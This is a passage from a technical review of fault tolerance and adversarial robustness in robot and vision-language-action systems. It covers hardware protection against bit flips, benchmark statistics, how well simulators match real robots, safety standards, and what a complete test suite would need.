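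The planner's success rate collapsed at a bit error rate of about one in 50 million, while the controller's held up until about one in 10,000. By these figures, the controller tolerates an error rate 5,000 times as high. The ratio is only approximate, because Xie and colleagues also describe both parts as robust at one in 10 million, which is a higher error rate than the one at which the planner collapsed.

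They give two reasons for the gap. One bad plan can send the agent off course for hundreds of steps, while the controller can correct a bad action at the next step. The planner also contains a few numbers that are far larger than the rest, and each layer rescales its values using their overall size, so one large error can distort all the other values in the layer.

The controller's tolerance also depends on what the agent is doing. A wrong step hardly matters while the agent is looking for a tree, but chopping the tree down takes a series of precise hits.

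### Three protections and their results

Xie and colleagues' simplest protection is a circuit that replaces any result outside its normal range with zero. Most correct results are close to zero, so zero is usually much closer to the correct value than the faulty result was. At a bit error rate of one in 100,000, the circuit raised the planner's success rate from 0% to 85% on the wooden pickaxe task and from 0% to 83% on the stone one. It adds 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power.

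The second protection spreads out the planner's unusually large numbers. Before the planner runs, Xie and colleagues multiply some of its weights by a rotation matrix, whose simplest form is

H = (1/√2) × [1 1; 1 −1]

The rotation turns the pair (8, 0) into about (5.7, 5.7), which has the same length but no outlier. The next layer's weights include the reverse rotation, so the planner's answer stays the same when there are no errors. Because normal values are smaller, the range check can also use a tighter limit. With both protections, the planner succeeded in 85.6% of stone-pickaxe runs when one bit in 100 was wrong, compared with 90.4% when one in a million was.

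The third protection adjusts the controller's voltage during the task. The measure is the *entropy* of the controller's choice,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability it gives to action i. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. Low entropy suggests that one particular action matters, so the chip raises the voltage. A small extra network predicts the entropy from the image and the subtask, and the voltage changes every five steps.

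At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. The range check raised its success rate to an average of 71% of the error-free level, and adding the rotation raised it to 97%. When Xie and colleagues lowered the voltage as far as each of eight tasks allowed, the range check saved 11.1% of the computing energy, the rotation another 18.8% and the variable voltage another 10.7%, or 40.6% in total. Their energy figures count failed runs as if they had lasted the full number of steps, so an agent can't appear efficient by failing early.

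The tests behind "no loss of success" could miss a loss of a few percentage points. When two success rates are near 90% and each comes from 100 runs, a difference of less than about eight points could plausibly be due to chance.

Memory access also uses energy, so the estimated energy saving for the whole chip is 29.5% to 37.3% across six models, including OpenVLA. Xie and colleagues estimate that this would extend a robot's battery life by 15% to 30%, but only if computing uses at least about as much energy as the motors. On the MAVBench drone, the same percentage saving would extend the flight by about 1%. All these results come from simulations, including some of a Minecraft agent, which has no motors.

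### Protecting only the vulnerable stages

Protecting all of a machine's stages equally is wasteful when they differ so much in sensitivity. Wan, Gan and colleagues instead propose matching the protection to each stage's vulnerability, which they call vulnerability-adaptive protection, or VAP. They injected bit flips into Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, and measured the *error propagation rate*, the share of errors that affect the software's final output. The rates were 20.3%, 70.8% and 80.2% for three programs near the end of the chain, which turn a path into steering and speed commands. Each takes less than 0.1 milliseconds to run, whereas detecting objects in the camera image takes 42.2 milliseconds. The most vulnerable programs therefore take the least computing to duplicate.

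VAP uses software to look for sudden jumps in the output of sensing, perception and localisation, much like Hsiao and colleagues' detectors. Planning and control run on duplicated hardware, which stores correct states and reruns a program if the copies disagree. Here are the results for the light road vehicle:

| Protection | Computing delay | Nearest avoidable obstacle | Driving time | Errors reaching the output |
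|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 7.74 h | 46.5% |
| Jump detection everywhere | 245 ms | 5.47 m | 7.20 h | 24.2% |
| Running everything twice | 347 ms | 6.05 m | 6.62 h | 11.7% |
| Three computers | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 5.59 h | 0% |
| Saving and restoring states everywhere | 610 ms | 7.56 m | 6.42 h | 0% |
| VAP | 173 ms | 5.05 m | 7.67 h | 0% |

At 5.6 metres per second, every extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 56 centimetres to the vehicle's stopping distance. Saving and restoring the state of the whole system removes the errors but makes the vehicle react far too slowly.

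Jump detection works badly on control commands because correct commands also jump. An emergency stop, for example, looks like an error. For the program with the 80.2% error rate, false alarms caused 97.3% of jump detection's failures.

The results for the MAVBench drone are similar. VAP cut mission failures after a fault from 12.2% to zero and lengthened the mission from 107.5 to 108.3 seconds. Three computers also cut failures to zero, and the mission took 109.5 seconds.

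The zeros show only that no injected error got through. The claim that VAP can satisfy ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for car electronics, is too strong on this evidence, because ASIL-D also requires protection against permanent faults and VAP was designed for transient bit flips in processors. Its ranking of the stages holds only for those bit flips. Perception is the least vulnerable stage in that ranking, but noise in every depth reading and patterns on stop signs did their damage there, so an engineer needs a separate ranking for each kind of fault.

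### Does training against attacks cost accuracy?

In *adversarial training*, a network learns from inputs altered to make it fail. A common form of the objective is

minimise L(x) + λ × max L(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the network's error, x a normal input and δ the most harmful change within the limit ε. A larger λ gives more weight to attacked inputs. Researchers working on image classifiers already regarded accuracy and robustness as competing aims in 2019, when a method called TRADES introduced a weight to balance the two. The usual argument is that a network has to ignore fine details an attacker could alter, even though some of them help it with normal images.

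*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) extends this argument to VLA models. It gives 5% to 15% as the typical loss of clean accuracy from adversarial fine-tuning, and derives a limit on how much capability and robustness a model can have together. Current models are very far below that limit, so there is plenty of room to improve both at once. The limit also doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose under any particular training method.

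In experiments on robot policies, the average loss in performance has been smaller. Guo and colleagues trained π0 against worst-case errors in its commands and against whichever input disturbance was most harmful at the time. Average success under 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model runs about as fast as before, whereas BYOVLA, the image-repair method, took about 50 times as long per task.

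Success improved mostly on disturbances like those in the training. External force on the arm was not among them, and success there rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. A cruder method, training on randomly chosen input disturbances, raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 54.5% but lowered success with ambiguous or distracting instructions from 79.2% to 56.7%. The average over all 17 disturbances fell slightly, to 61.8%. Training can therefore improve success under one disturbance and reduce it under another, with little effect on success when there are no disturbances.

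Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained the part of OpenVLA that processes images to resist a patch covering about 5% of the picture. These are the failure rates before and after training:

| LIBERO tasks | No patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 17.9% | 100% → 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% → 17.3% | 100% → 58.6% |
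| Goal | 26.9% → 22.8% | 100% → 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% → 49.0% | 100% → 91.2% |

Failures without a patch rose by about 1.5 points on average across the four groups. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the well-known trade-off, but the average combines a clear loss on two groups with a clear gain on another. Each figure is based on 1,500 runs, so those three changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

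Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and when it does, the amount depends on the method and the task. Tests on clean inputs can also miss the loss. A policy that learns to ignore changes in lighting may become blind to colour, the problem in the subtitle of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026). If every task has only one cup, the test won't show that the robot can't tell a red cup from a blue one.

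### Comparing systems without a single score

One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A buyer who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose a dominated system. In the table for the road vehicle, VAP dominates jump detection, running everything twice, and saving and restoring states. It doesn't dominate the unprotected system, which has a shorter delay and a longer driving time, or the three-computer system, which reacts 9 milliseconds sooner. VAP, the unprotected system and the three-computer system are therefore *non-dominated*, and the choice among them depends on what the buyer needs.

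Here are four invented systems:

| System | Success without faults | Success under faults | Latency | Energy per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 100 ms | 75 kJ |
| B | 95% | 85% | 200 ms | 100 kJ |
| C | 90% | 75% | 125 ms | 60 kJ |
| D | 94% | 80% | 250 ms | 120 kJ |

B dominates D. To give each system a single score, a tester might convert latency and energy to percentages by dividing the best value by the system's own. B's latency would then score 100/200 = 50%, and its energy 60/100 = 60%. The tester multiplies each of the four percentages by a weight and adds them up:

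| Weights (no faults / faults / latency / energy) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 84.5 | 72.5 | **86.3** | 66.0 |
| 20 / 70 / 5 / 5 | 70.6 | **84.0** | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| 40 / 10 / 40 / 10 | **93.2** | 72.5 | 85.5 | 66.6 |

Each of the three non-dominated systems wins under one set of weights, with the same measurements throughout. A benchmark that publishes only the equal-weight score would lead a buyer who mainly needs protection against faults to choose C, even though B is better for that buyer.

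A good compromise may also never rank first on a weighted average, whatever the weights. Suppose three systems score 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 45 and 45 on two measures. The third is non-dominated, but its weighted average is always 45, while at least one of the other two always averages 50 or more.

A more useful approach is to plot success without faults against success under faults, label each point with its latency and energy, and show dominated systems in grey. Buyers can then apply their own limits. A buyer who needs at least 70% success under faults and a latency of at most 150 milliseconds could choose only C.

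The plot needs margins of error, because B's one-point lead over D when there are no faults could be due to chance. Accidental faults and attacks again need separate plots.

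## Whether a test result holds on real machines

A buyer who picks a robot by its simulated scores assumes three things: that the gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce, that the test measures the ability it claims to measure, and that the simulator behaves enough like the real world. Any of these can be false even if the other two are true. For example, a million simulated runs almost rule out chance as the cause of the gap, but they don't make the simulator more realistic.

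### How far chance can move a score

If a robot succeeds in k of n runs, the fraction p = k/n is only an estimate of its true success rate. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around that estimate. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which also works well near 0% and 100%, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

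with z = 1.96.

In LIBERO-MOR's undisturbed runs, Chen and colleagues recorded 190 successes in 200 (95%) for AVA-VLA and 188 in 200 (94%) for CogACT. The confidence interval is 91.0% to 97.3% for AVA-VLA and 89.8% to 96.5% for CogACT. The interval for the difference runs from 3.7 points in CogACT's favour to 5.8 points in AVA-VLA's, so these results don't establish which model is better.

A test without failures needs only a simple calculation. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

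q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Several of the printed stop-sign attacks caused no violation in 30 simulated runs. At 95% confidence, the true violation rate for each of these attacks, averaged over the three speeds, could still be as high as 9.5%. With only five runs and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%.

### Paired and repeated runs

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by giving both robots the same tasks and starting positions. Runs in which both succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. If b is the number of runs that only the first robot completes and c the number that only the second completes, the test statistic is

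z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be unusual if the robots were equally good.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares the method JAM with baselines on 1,506 shared tasks from LIBERO-Plus. With one underlying model and a moved camera, JAM alone succeeded on 71 tasks and the baseline alone on 9, so z is 6.9. With another underlying model, the counts were 31 and 28, so z is 0.4. A paired test would not make the difference between AVA-VLA and CogACT significant. Even if they had disagreed on only two runs, both in AVA-VLA's favour, z would be 2/√2, or 1.4.

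Runs from the same starting position can differ between computers. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten LIBERO tasks on two computers with the same graphics card but different processors. The simulated physics diverged in all ten tasks, and in five the difference reached the camera images and the robot's actions. In one task, a tiny difference at the first step changed the images at step 54 and the success signal at step 88. Repeats on the same computer were identical. Testers comparing a run containing a flipped bit with a clean run should therefore use the same computer for both, because a difference caused by the processor could look like an effect of the fault.

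The formulas for single success rates also assume that runs are independent, and repeats of the same task usually aren't. A robot that misses a cup once will often miss it again from the same position. If m runs share each starting position and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one of their tests, Jiang and colleagues ran 24 starting positions 12 times each, and they point out that their intervals ignore the repetition. If repeats always ended the same way, the 288 runs would be worth only 24, and the margin of error around a success rate of 60% would be about 18 points instead of 6.

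LIBERO-MOR tests each model in 13,200 disturbed runs, using each of 200 starting situations 66 times. If the correlation between runs that share a starting situation (ρ) were 0.2, these runs would provide about as much information as 940 independent runs. CogACT's 8.7-point lead over AVA-VLA would still be larger than the margin of error, which would be about 4.5 points.

### An audit of five benchmarks

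A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.03% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. The margin of error is about 0.8 points. The model succeeded in 83.9% of the variants that test the wording of instructions, but *RoboSeed* warns that this doesn't show that it understands all language variations.

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues audited five popular simulated benchmarks for robot arms. The most popular, LIBERO, appeared in 79 new papers in March 2026. CALVIN gives the robot chains of five instructions, SimplerEnv imitates two real robot setups, RoboCasa has kitchen tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 has varied tasks for two arms.

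Researchers first checked for shortcuts by training a deliberately small model, with about 90 million parameters and no large-scale training on robot data. On most of the benchmarks, the model couldn't process text and received a task number instead of a written instruction.

| Benchmark | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four groups of tasks | 92.4% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |
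| CALVIN, unfamiliar scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% |

The LIBERO figures slightly overstate the small model's performance, because Jiang and colleagues kept whichever saved version scored best on the test itself. Using the last version instead lowers its average from 97.6% to 95.1%. That is still high enough to support their conclusion that a good LIBERO score isn't evidence that a model understands instructions, though a model with a good score may still understand them.

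Jiang and colleagues next checked whether published improvements were larger than chance alone would explain. Most papers give only an average, which isn't enough for a paired test, so the team worked out which run-by-run results could have produced each pair of averages. They counted an improvement as provably significant only if every possible set of results passed the test. On LIBERO 19.8% of claimed records qualified, and on SimplerEnv 19.7%, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other claims could still be true, and some might pass if researchers published the outcome of each run.

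The third check was for *creeping overfitting*, in which models become too closely adapted to a benchmark. CALVIN varies the positions of the blocks in training but always uses the same positions in its test. When Jiang and colleagues drew new test positions from the training range, the model X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain instead of 4.17. In a stacking task on SimplerEnv, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3% when the cubes started on top of other blocks. But on LIBERO, new starting positions drawn in the same way as the official ones changed the success rates of three models by less than one percentage point, so these models had not simply memorised the official positions.

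The last check, on training data, applied only to SimplerEnv, which lets researchers train on any data. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 simulated demonstrations per task close to the test positions and trained a small model on each set. Together these models succeeded in 91 of 96 runs, compared with a reported 92 for the much larger X-VLA. A score on this benchmark therefore can't show whether a model adapts to unfamiliar conditions or was trained on positions close to those in the test.

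### What the audit means for suites built on LIBERO

Most robustness suites for VLA models are built from LIBERO tasks, so they have the same shortcut. Fei and colleagues had already found signs of it when they tested OpenVLA-OFT without instructions. It would be useful to run the small model through the same disturbances. If it kept as much of its success under rewording as the large models do, the rewording test would not measure how well a model understands language.

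Jiang and colleagues also argue that LIBERO-Plus tests the robot in conditions absent from its training data, so a drop in performance may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. This is a fair objection to using LIBERO-Plus to audit LIBERO, but it matters less for measuring resilience, because a knocked camera or a worn joint will often be absent from the training data too.

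### Comparing simulated and real results

Researchers usually compare a simulator with reality by running the same policies in both. Besides the rank correlation, they often report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Both correlations can be high even when every simulated success rate is wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, although the comparison between policies stayed the same. Such a simulator is useful for choosing a policy but not for estimating how often that policy will fail.

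Several teams have compared their simulators' results with those of RoboArena, a network of laboratories that compares policies on real arms without telling the evaluators which policy is which. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with 752 real picking trials. *RoboLab* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.68 and a perfect rank correlation of 1.00, but it ranked only four policies, and two unrelated rankings of four would match exactly one time in 24. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a neural network rather than a physics engine generates the camera images. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched the real one, and the correlation improved as the number of trials grew. These are mostly developers' checks of their own simulators, and they compare general performance rather than the effect of particular disturbances.

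Fewer studies test whether a disturbance does the same harm in simulation as on real machines. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results for four policies on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. For *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real trials with three models, seven tasks and five disturbances, such as changes to the camera view. They first adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements of a real one. Simulated and real scores for progress through each task were strongly correlated under every disturbance, with p-values below 0.001. Such low p-values are strong evidence that the scores are related, but they don't show that the simulator is accurate enough for a given purpose.

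A later comparison by another team was less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) covers five policies, nine tasks and three simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. These are the rank correlations with the real robot:

| Disturbance | VLA-Arena | SimplerEnv | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, contrast and lighting | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
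| Layout of objects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's simulator ranked the policies in exactly the same order as tests on real robots for language disturbances, but its ranking for visual disturbances was unrelated to the real one. Evidence that a simulator is realistic for one type of disturbance therefore doesn't show that it is realistic for another.

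These correlations are rough. Two unrelated orderings of five policies would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Each policy had five real runs per task for each type of disturbance, or about 45 over nine tasks. That gives a margin of error of up to 14 points, so some of the disagreement may come from chance in the real tests. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports narrower intervals after its team simulated 200 starting positions per policy, but extra simulated runs don't reduce the margin of error in the real tests.

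The order of the most harmful disturbances also differed between simulators. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by layout, wording and vision. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena layout reduced performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. The disturbance that appears to be a model's weakest point may therefore depend on the simulator as much as on the model.

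Training the policies briefly in REALM before the test raised the average rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best match. With 20, the pattern of harm across disturbances matched reality less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the models had fitted the simulator too closely. The researchers chose ten using the same real results, so 0.875 is probably optimistic for a new robot.

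The same robot program can perform differently in two simulators. In *VABAR*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran identical human-written programs in two versions of their benchmark, which differ in textures, lighting and object models. In the harder cable-routing task, the programs succeeded in 46.7% of runs in one version and 5.0% in the other. *VABAR* reports 30 runs per condition, though 5.0% isn't a possible result with 30 runs (40 would fit). The gap is far too large to be chance with either number of runs, so at least one version must be a poor guide to how the programs would perform on a real cable.

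Neither the REALM validation nor the later comparison included delayed commands, flipped bits or failed sensors on the real arm. The evidence that simulation predicts the effect of a disturbance comes mostly from changes to lighting, objects and wording, so there is much less evidence that simulated results for hardware and timing faults hold on real machines.

### Shared tests on real robots

Results from real machines are hard to compare because laboratories rarely run the same test. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between realism, broad access, and assurance that everyone did the same task under the same rules. Simulators are less realistic. Competitions bring all the robots together under the same judges, but many teams can't afford to attend. Standard sets of objects are cheap to send out, but readers can't easily tell from a paper or video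 whether a team followed the rules.

ManipulationNet tries to combine all three. It sends identical kits of objects to laboratories, which run the tasks on their own robots whenever they like. A program on the laboratory's computer gives the instructions and sends the results to a central server, and a person checks the scoring. One group of tasks tests physical skills, and another tests reasoning about instructions and images.

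This is a better basis for comparing real robots than separate experiments in each laboratory, but its tasks are organized by skill rather than by disturbance. RoboArena has a similar gap. Sedlacek and colleagues note that it doesn't vary one disturbance at a time and that its setups often change. A laboratory can use such a network to measure how well its arm inserts a plug, but not yet how much worse the arm does when a joint sensor drifts.

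### From a score to a safety argument

Safety engineers treat a test score as one piece of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The 30 stop-sign runs, for example, could support the claim that a car fails to stop at an attacked sign less than 10% of the time in that simulator at those speeds. A claim about an icy street would need more evidence, such as braking tests on ice, and a reason to believe that the camera detects signs in winter as it does in the simulator.

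Two voluntary standards and one law build on this idea in different ways:

| Document | Whom or what it covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety-related electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles, except mopeds | Voluntary; second edition published in 2018 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision | Voluntary; first published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |
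| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems on the EU market | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by system malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still control the car. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. At the strictest level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this through driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and the share of faults that the safety mechanisms catch, which fault injection helps to measure. A companion standard,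 ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see into low sun.

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case that states its claims and gives the reasoning and evidence behind them. The developer must also have independent assessors check the result and keep monitoring the product in use. The standard sets no minimum benchmark score or number of test miles, so it can adapt to new technology, but two companies can both follow it with very different tests.

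Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans, and protected against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool a model. The provider must declare the accuracy measures in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

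These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cars and drones have their own EU approval laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. But the Commission has to take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI under those laws.

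### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power outage that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the cause in a blog post a few days later. It had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its plan is safe. The power cut caused many cars to send requests at about the same time, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it said it would change them and give the cars information about power cuts.

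An invented example shows why a test with one car would miss this. Suppose that a city has 800 cars and 40 remote workers, and that each answer takes half a minute, so the workers can answer 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening each car asks about once every two hours. That is roughly seven requests a minute, and hardly anyone waits. In a power cut, each car drives for five minutes between requests. The workers can't answer more than 80 a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer only once every ten minutes:

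800 / 80 = 10 = 5 (driving) + 0.5 (answering) + 4.5 (waiting)

A tester who drives one car past a row of dark traffic signals will measure a stop of half a minute. With the whole fleet on the road, the average stop is five minutes, even though each car and each remote worker behaves exactly as in the test. To find this problem, the tester has to simulate the fleet and its remote workers together, with the signals failing for all the cars at once.

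## What a complete test suite would contain

A test suite detects only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. For example, a test of one car on a dark street can't reveal a backlog that builds up across a fleet. The suite's specification therefore has to start with a list of what can go wrong. The list below extends the fault table from Wan and colleagues' 2022 survey to cover actuators and instructions.

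| What the tester disturbs | Minimum tests |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Noise, blur, a blocked view, missing readings and slow drift |
| Computing hardware | Transient and permanent bit flips, in the processor and in memory |
| Software and timing | A crashed program, a wrong result, a late result |
| Communication | Messages that arrive late, out of order, altered or not at all |
| Actuators | Weak, biased and locked motors |
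| Surroundings | Weather, light, friction, unexpected objects and people |
| Instructions | New wording with the same meaning, a new meaning, no instruction |
| Other robots | A lost teammate, false information from a teammate, a failed shared server |

The tester applies each disturbance at random and at several severities, then in combination with others. Separately, the tester searches for the worst case that a stated threat model allows.

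For each test, the suite records the effect on the component's output, the machine's movements and the mission. A drone that delivers its parcel after missing a wall by ten centimetres has completed the mission, and only the record of its movements shows how close it came to crashing.

The results should include success with and without the disturbance, the share of success retained under the disturbance, the worst case found, how often and how fast the machine recovers, safety violations, latency and energy use.

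### What six suites cover

No existing suite comes close to meeting this specification. In the table, "partly" means a suite covers only some forms of an item, except for retained success, where it means readers can calculate the figure from two published rates.

| | RobotPerf | RobustBench | MAVFI | Colosseum V2 | LIBERO-MOR | RoboRecover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbs sensors | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
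| Disturbs computing hardware | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Disturbs software and timing | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Disturbs communication | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Disturbs actuators | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Disturbs surroundings | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Disturbs instructions | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disturbs other robots | No | No | No | No | No | No |
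| Random or preset disturbances | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Graded severity | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Targeted search | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Combined disturbances | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Scores component output | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Scores machine behaviour | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Scores the mission | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
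| Reports clean success | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports retained success | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reports worst case found | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reports recovery | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Reports safety violations | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reports latency | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Reports energy | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |

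None of the six disturbs other robots or counts safety violations separately from failed missions, although AVFI, the fault injector for simulated cars, counts accidents. Only MAVFI disturbs computing hardware, and it leaves out memory and permanent faults. Only Colosseum V2 combines disturbances, but it applies all of them at once, so a failure can't be traced to a particular combination.

The most serious gap is in testing against attacks. Of the six suites, only Croce and colleagues' RobustBench searches for the worst case, and it tests only the output of an image classifier. Researchers have attacked whole simulated cars and robot arms in individual experiments, but none of the suites lets a buyer compare two machines under such attacks.

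RobotPerf would be a good starting point for the timing and communication tests. It already replays recorded sensor messages through a robot's software and controls how fast they arrive, so fairly small changes to RobotPerf would let a tester drop or delay some of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also state that their design can be extended to measure whether the software does its job correctly.

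### The test protocol

A complete suite needs a fixed protocol as well as a list of disturbances, because two suites with the same list can still produce results that can't be compared. Each disturbed run needs a matching clean run with the same task, starting position, random seed and time limit. Chen and colleagues do most of this in LIBERO-MOR, where 200 clean runs per model serve as the reference for all 66 combinations of disturbance and severity. Reusing the clean runs reduces computation, but any chance error in a model's clean success rate shifts all 66 of its retained-success figures in the same direction. UniVLA's clean success rate of 79%, for example, has a margin of error of almost 6 points.

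The suite has to define each severity level exactly, and each level should change only one thing. LIBERO-MOR publishes its exact settings, which show that its test of missing proprioception changes two things between levels. At the mild level, the robot loses 10% of its joint readings and receives the previous value instead. At the medium level, it loses 50% and receives zeros. A model that fails at the medium level may be able to tolerate the missing readings but not the zeros.

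The tester should publish the seeds and the full list of runs, with a hash of the list file that changes whenever someone edits it. Chen and colleagues did this and found that some results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 carried the hash of an older list. Without the hash, other researchers could not have known that two versions existed. Chen and colleagues kept these results because the runs matched entries in the current list.

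Random and targeted tests need separate tracks, and the targeted track should state the threat model and the number of runs the search used.

Some disturbances should stay secret until the test, or developers will train for them. RoboRecover, by Li and colleagues, has fixed training and test sets, but both contain the same kinds of mishap. A stricter suite would hold back whole categories for the test, such as all gripper faults. The tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret list in advance, to prove later that nobody had changed the list to favour a particular robot. The tester would have to replace the list after each round.

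Each result should also be reported with the environment the machine operated in and the computer it used. Hsiao and colleagues specify their simulated obstacle courses by density and width, which are 0.05 and 6 metres for the sparse course and 0.2 and 10 metres for the dense one. They also ran the drone's software on two processors. The flight took 115 seconds and 61.7 kilojoules with a large desktop processor, and 322 seconds and 177.1 kilojoules with a small embedded processor, which is closer to what a drone might carry.

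The suite should include an unprotected system as a reference, so that buyers can see how much the protection reduces normal performance. RobustBench has no such reference because it lists only networks hardened against attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks and finds that the hardened ones are still substantially less accurate on clean images, though the gap has narrowed.

Measuring a robot's performance can change it. RobotPerf offers two methods for timing a program. One adds an extra program that listens for messages, which is easy to set up but changes the flow of data. The other records events from inside the software and adds an average of only 3.3 microseconds. A suite that injects delays of a few milliseconds should use the second method, because the first may distort the results.

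Finally, the tester should repeat a small part of the suite on a real machine. Morgan and colleagues did this for Colosseum V2, running 700 real trials of one policy, with 20 trials for each combination of five tasks and seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained only about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). Simulated and real results were closer when success was measured relative to the undisturbed condition, with an average difference of 12.3 percentage points. Simulation is therefore accurate enough to detect a disturbance that halves success, but not one that reduces it by 5%.

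### Why nobody can test everything

LIBERO-MOR applies one disturbance at a time, which takes 13,200 disturbed runs per model. Its 22 disturbances form 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs, and with three severities each, every pair has nine combinations. At 200 runs per combination, testing all pairs would take

231 × 9 × 200 = 415,800 runs per model

or 31.5 times as many. Testing every group of three would take 1,540 × 27 × 200, or about 8.3 million.

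Whether 415,800 runs are practical depends on the simulator. Hsiao and colleagues need about five minutes for one drone flight, so 415,800 flights would take almost four years on one computer. Colosseum V2 runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor, and Morgan and colleagues report that an evaluation with 200 runs for each task and disturbance takes less than half a day. But they measured the simulator's speed with ACT, a small model, and a large VLA model needs much more computing for each movement. The full specification also has far more than 22 disturbances. With 40, testing all pairs would take 1.4 million runs.

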